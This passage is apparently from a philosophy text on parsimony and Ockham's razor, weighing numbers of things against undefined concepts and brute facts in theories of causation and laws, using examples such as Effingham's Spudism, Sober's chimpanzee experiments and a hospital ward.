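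Effingham (2015), in *Properties are Potatoes?*, tests the condition that other things be equal with a deliberately absurd theory called Spudism, which identifies every property with a potato. Red, for example, is the potato Effingham ate last night. Spudism has fewer things and fewer basic kinds than a theory with both potatoes and properties, so we should prefer it if other things are equal. Other things surely aren't equal, but Effingham asks exactly what Spudism's disadvantage is. If someone objects that potatoes are solid and properties are not, a Spudist can reply that some properties are solid, just as philosophers who identify people with the regions of space they occupy accept that some regions pay taxes. Effingham argues that the methods philosophers use to defend respectable identifications would defend Spudism equally well. He concludes that this sort of economy is almost useless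 for choosing between theories, though it may favor having only one basic category.

A reductionist who identifies each causing with a part of history has to say which part it is: the dose, the recovery, the two together, or the whole pattern of doses and recoveries. If she chooses arbitrarily, her theory has the same sort of economy as Spudism. If she has a reason, she has begun to explain what causing is, and that explanation supports her theory more than the shorter list does.

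Even when two theories are otherwise level, the simpler one may not be more probable. Roche (2018) argues in *The Perils of Parsimony* that if "better" means "more probable", it is false that simpler theories are better, other things being equal. One difficulty is what "other things" includes. Given the evidence, the relative probability of two theories depends only on their priors and likelihoods. If both are equal, the theories are equally probable, even if one is simpler. If only the likelihoods are equal, the more complicated theory may have a higher prior for reasons unrelated to simplicity. For simplicity to count, "other things being equal" must therefore mean that everything affecting the priors is equal except simplicity. That assumes simplicity raises a theory's prior, and Huemer found no good argument for this in the philosophical disputes he examined.

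Fit with intuition is the hardest condition to assess. Cora's main evidence is her conviction that there is a fact about which wizard changed the prince. Scientists often accept a simple curve that misses some of their measurements, but McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that this does not justify philosophers in accepting a simple theory that conflicts with some of their intuitions. Simple models do well in science because complex ones tend to fit the noise in the data. But when intuitions are unreliable, the cause is usually a systematic bias, which simplicity does not correct. A smooth curve through the readings of ten thermometers may be more accurate than any one of them if their errors are small and random, but if all ten read two degrees too high, the curve will be too high by the same amount. Similarly, if people misjudge the wizards because they are used to cases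 with germs, most of them will make the same mistake. To discount Cora's intuition, her opponents need evidence of such a bias, and the simplicity of their theory is not evidence of one.

### One ability or one explanation

Sometimes two theories are roughly level and each side claims that its own is simpler. Sober gives an example from research on chimpanzees. In one set of experiments, people took food away if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees adapted by reaching in ways the people could not see. The chimpanzees may have formed beliefs about what the people could see, or they may only have learned how to respond to the people's behavior.

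Skeptics argue that everyone already agrees that chimpanzees can keep track of behavior, so we don't need to add an ability to keep track of minds. Defenders of the mind-reading hypothesis reply that it covers every experiment, while the skeptics need a different explanation for each. To explain ten experiments, the skeptics would posit one ability and ten separate rules for responding to behavior, while their opponents would posit two abilities and one general explanation. The skeptics' theory is simpler if we count abilities, but not if we count explanations.

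Sober points out that a single unifying process may also be more complicated than any of the processes it replaces. In this dispute, researchers can at least look for a new experiment in which mind reading and the rules about behavior lead to different predictions, whereas Ben and Cora would make the same predictions about any trial.

### Exchanging things for concepts

In metaphysics, the two measures that most often conflict are the number of things and the number of undefined concepts. Suppose that a rose is red because it stands in the relation of instantiation to the property of redness. A philosopher can include this relation in her list of things that exist. She can also remove it and leave the word "instantiates" undefined, which gives her one fewer thing but one more undefined concept. Cora has the same choice between listing causings as things and leaving "caused" undefined.

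Sider warns in *Writing the Book of the World* that reducing the number of things in a theory by adding undefined concepts brings complexity of its own, because a theory with a great many undefined concepts describes a very complicated world, however few things are in it.

Cowling concluded from exchanges like these that neither measure counts for more than the other. The exchanges are a good reason not to give things absolute priority, but they don't show that things and concepts have equal weight. Even if a thing counted ten times as much as a concept, a philosopher could refuse to add eleven concepts to remove one thing. Cowling himself says it would be surprising if every concept counted for exactly thirteen objects.

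Some theories that seem to trade a larger ontology for a simpler ideology do not get the simpler ideology. Lewis said that believing in many concrete worlds let him do without undefined concepts of possibility and necessity. Rubio replies that a theory of worlds needs undefined concepts of its own, such as a relation that determines which worlds are possible from the standpoint of which others. With that relation, the theory can express everything that a simple language of "possibly" and "necessarily" can, and more. By Rubio's test, the simple language is therefore at least as economical in its concepts as Lewis's, and it does not require the worlds. If Rubio is right, Lewis added the worlds without getting the simpler ideology he claimed.

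### Four theories and two sets of weights

The ranking of theories of causation can depend on how much a concept counts compared with a thing. The earlier count for the ward of four patients included only the concepts needed to describe what is fundamental. Suppose we instead count every undefined term a theory needs to state all its claims about the ward, such as the claim that a dose caused a recovery.

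The reductionist, Ben and the believer in a basic causal relation all leave "causes" undefined. Ben also leaves "law" undefined, while the others define a law as part of the best summary. The believer in powers leaves "has the power to" undefined and defines causing as the exercise of a power, which assumes that "exercise" does not need a separate entry. The last two columns give each theory's total score under two sets of weights, and a lower score is better.

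| Theory | Fundamental things added | Undefined terms added | Thing = 1, term = 1 | Thing = 1, term = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History alone, laws as summaries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| History plus a primitive law | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| History plus a primitive causal relation | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Basic powers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

When terms and things count equally, the primitive law comes second, ahead of the causal relation and the powers. When a term counts five times as much as a thing, the order reverses and the primitive law comes last. The law and the causal relation tie when a term counts as much as two things, but in a hospital with 3,000 recoveries, a term would have to count as much as 2,999. Which theory of causation is better would then depend on the size of the hospital, which is strange. Counting fundamental kinds instead avoids this result, but then the law and the relation each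 add one kind, and the relation ranks higher because it needs fewer terms.

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. The history-alone theory always ranks first because no other theory has fewer things or fewer terms. Cora's theory includes both the law and the causal relation, so it has four fundamental things and two undefined terms. Ben's has one fundamental thing and the same two terms, so hers never scores better than his. But these results depend on the choice of measures. A critic of reductionism could add another, such as the number of facts that a theory leaves unexplained.

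### The choice of language

The number of undefined terms in a theory also depends on how the theory is written. Suppose that one event causes another exactly when the second would not have occurred without the first. One philosopher leaves "causes" undefined and uses it to define "would not have occurred without". Another does the reverse. A third leaves both undefined and adds a statement that they always apply to the same events. All three believe the same things about the world, but the third uses two undefined terms and the others use one each.

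Reductionists face this choice even when they describe history, because they describe it in terms of intrinsic features. Cowling points out that we can define duplicates as things that share all their intrinsic properties, or define an intrinsic property as one that never differs between duplicates.

A philosopher can reduce the number of undefined terms further with a trick. She introduces one undefined phrase, "bears relation number n to", and stipulates that relation 1 is being a part of something and relation 2 is causing it. This phrase replaces two terms, and she could add a thousand more relations without adding another undefined term.

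Cowling's proposal to count kinds of concept handles these examples fairly well. If "causes" and "would not have occurred without" belong to one kind, all three philosophers have equally simple theories. The numbered phrase evidently combines concepts of different kinds, so using it does not make a theory simpler.

"Causes" and "would not have occurred without" do not always apply to the same events. A dose may cause a recovery that a second drug would otherwise have caused. We therefore can't use interdefinability, the sign Cowling suggested, to show that the concepts belong to one kind.

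Rubio thinks that counting kinds of concept also fails as a guide to the truth. His example involves intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a statement requires a proof of it. Kurt Gödel translated this logic into ordinary logic with one extra phrase, which we can read as "it is provable that". The translation contains a kind of concept that the original seems to lack, yet Rubio regards the two theories as logically equivalent and therefore equally probable. Cowling could reply that an intuitionist's "not" already means something like "it is not provable that", so the original contained the extra kind too. That reply is reasonable, but it requires us to know what a theory's words mean, and not just how many symbols it has, before we can count its kinds.

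Cowling mentions another approach, which avoids separating things from concepts by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce the data. But the program can leave out Cora's causings if the data are the hospital's records, while it has to reproduce them somehow if the data include which doses caused which recoveries. Ben and Cora would then disagree about what the program should print.

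### Whether either measure comes first

de Melo argues that no principle tells us whether to prefer fewer things or fewer concepts when we can't have both. He adds that we often can't tell how well a theory does on either measure. Lewis, for example, claimed that his possible worlds did not add a kind of thing, because they were of the same kind as the actual world. An opponent could reply that the actual world has essential features that the others lack, and nobody has an agreed way of deciding what counts as a kind. de Melo concludes that an appeal to simplicity is at most pragmatic or aesthetic. He extends this pessimism to much of philosophy and even to parts of science.

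De Melo asks too much when he complains that a theory that is probably true may still be false, and that a metaphysician wants to know what there is, not what there probably is. A doctor also wants to know which treatment works, and she reasonably acts on probabilities. His point about conflicting measures is stronger, and the reversed ranking of the law and the causal relation illustrates it. But it doesn't apply when one theory is at least as economical as its rival on every measure, as Ben's is compared with Cora's. De Melo allows that comparisons are easier when only one kind of simplicity is involved. To resist the razor when the measures don't conflict, he has to rely on his separate claim that simplicity is no sign of truth.

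In *Brute Fact Parsimony*, forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, McIntyre argues that fundamental things and undefined concepts both count against a theory because they commit it to brute facts, which are facts that no other fact grounds. The rule to have few things and the rule to have few concepts would then both be applications of a rule against brute facts, which would give us a common measure for weighing one against the other.

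This would remove one of Ben's difficulties. If his law is a thing, its existence is a brute fact. If "it is a law that" is only an undefined phrase, the brute fact is that it is a law that three in four recover. He has one brute fact about laws either way, so it no longer matters which description he chooses. McIntyre also allows facts to be brute relative to a particular domain. This could explain why chemists care about the number of atoms in a molecule, although atoms are not fundamental.

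McIntyre suggests that his proposal may help in the debate over laws. The falling stones are a useful test. Someone releases 100 stones, and all of them fall. Without a basic law, the 100 releases and the 100 falls are all brute facts about what happens. Adding a law that released stones fall changes the count in one of two ways:

| Theory | Brute facts | Kinds of brute fact |
|---|---|---|
| No basic law | 200 | 1 |
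| A basic law that grounds the falls | 101 | 2 |
| A basic law that does not ground the falls | 201 | 2 |

If the law grounds the falls, the theory with the law has 101 brute facts and reductionism has 200, so counting facts favors the law. Counting kinds of fact instead favors reductionism, because its brute facts all concern what happens. Effingham, who treats brute truths as a separate measure of simplicity, also distinguishes number from kind. He notes that if space is continuous, and it is a brute fact which regions contain matter, then there are infinitely many brute facts, all of one kind. In such a world, a theory with basic laws may still have infinitely many brute facts about the initial arrangement of matter, so counting may not distinguish it from reductionism.

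The comparison also depends on whether laws ground what happens. Emery holds that laws explain their instances metaphysically, which would support the figure of 101. Loewer denies this, and if he is right about basic laws too, Ben has 201 brute facts and the reductionist has 200. Ben's actual law for the hospital only gives chances. It can't ground the fact that a particular patient recovered, because she could have failed to recover under the same law, so the law adds a brute fact without removing any of the individual ones.

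Cutter and Saad, in *The Problem of Nomological Harmony*, raise another question about what to count. Our universe's laws apply to the states it is in and generate further states. It might have started in a state to which its laws did not apply, as if the only laws concerned magnets and there were no magnets. The match seems to need an explanation. Even if the law and the starting state together ground the match, so that it isn't brute, that leaves open why a law and a state that fit each other exist. The solutions they consider include essential causal powers and reductionist laws. If laws only summarize history, they can hardly fail to fit it, which is an advantage we might miss if we only counted ungrounded facts.

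If McIntyre's proposal works, it is still progress, because it replaces two measures with one. But it leaves open the choice between number and kind, and it makes the dispute about laws partly a dispute about what grounds what.

### Preferring, suspending judgment and denying

Suppose that the conditions are met and the razor favors Ben's theory over Cora's. Three different results are possible, and they need different support.

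De Melo thinks that appeals to simplicity can support a working preference between otherwise equal theories, like that of the hospital statistician who leaves Cora's relation out of her calculations. He points out, though, that metaphysicians want more than this.

Another result, under the razor of silence, is that we suspend judgment about the posit. The skeptics about chimpanzees, for example, say only that the experiments do not require mind reading.

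The strongest conclusion would be that Cora's relation does not exist. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that if a lower mental faculty is enough to explain an animal's behavior, we should deny that the animal used a higher one. According to Sober, Morgan thought this followed from Darwin's theory of natural selection and did not regard it as a version of Ockham's razor. Morgan's reason for denial was therefore a claim about how minds evolved, and someone who denies Cora's relation needs a comparable reason to think it improbable. Showing that Ben's theory is the better of the two is not enough because, as Sober stresses, an argument can make a hypothesis more plausible than before without making it probable. For example, humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. This is some evidence that chimpanzees feel empathy too, but it does not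 show that they probably do.

In *Skepticism and Ontological Parsimony* (2026; abstract on PhilPeople), McIntyre also discusses a general principle that would support denial: we should disbelieve in undetectable posits unless we have some reason not to. Cora's relation seems to be undetectable, since every trial would turn out the same without it. But the principle also affects the debate about the external world. Skeptics argue that our experiences would be the same if there were no such world, and they usually conclude that we should suspend judgment. McIntyre argues that if we combine their argument with this principle, we should instead disbelieve in the external world.

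Schaffer could not easily use the principle against Cora, because he rejects other arguments on the ground that they would eliminate the external world. He could say that the external world is different because it explains why our experiences are so orderly, while Cora's relation explains nothing about the recoveries that Ben's law doesn't already explain. Cora would have to answer that facts other than the recoveries also need explaining, including which wizard changed the prince.
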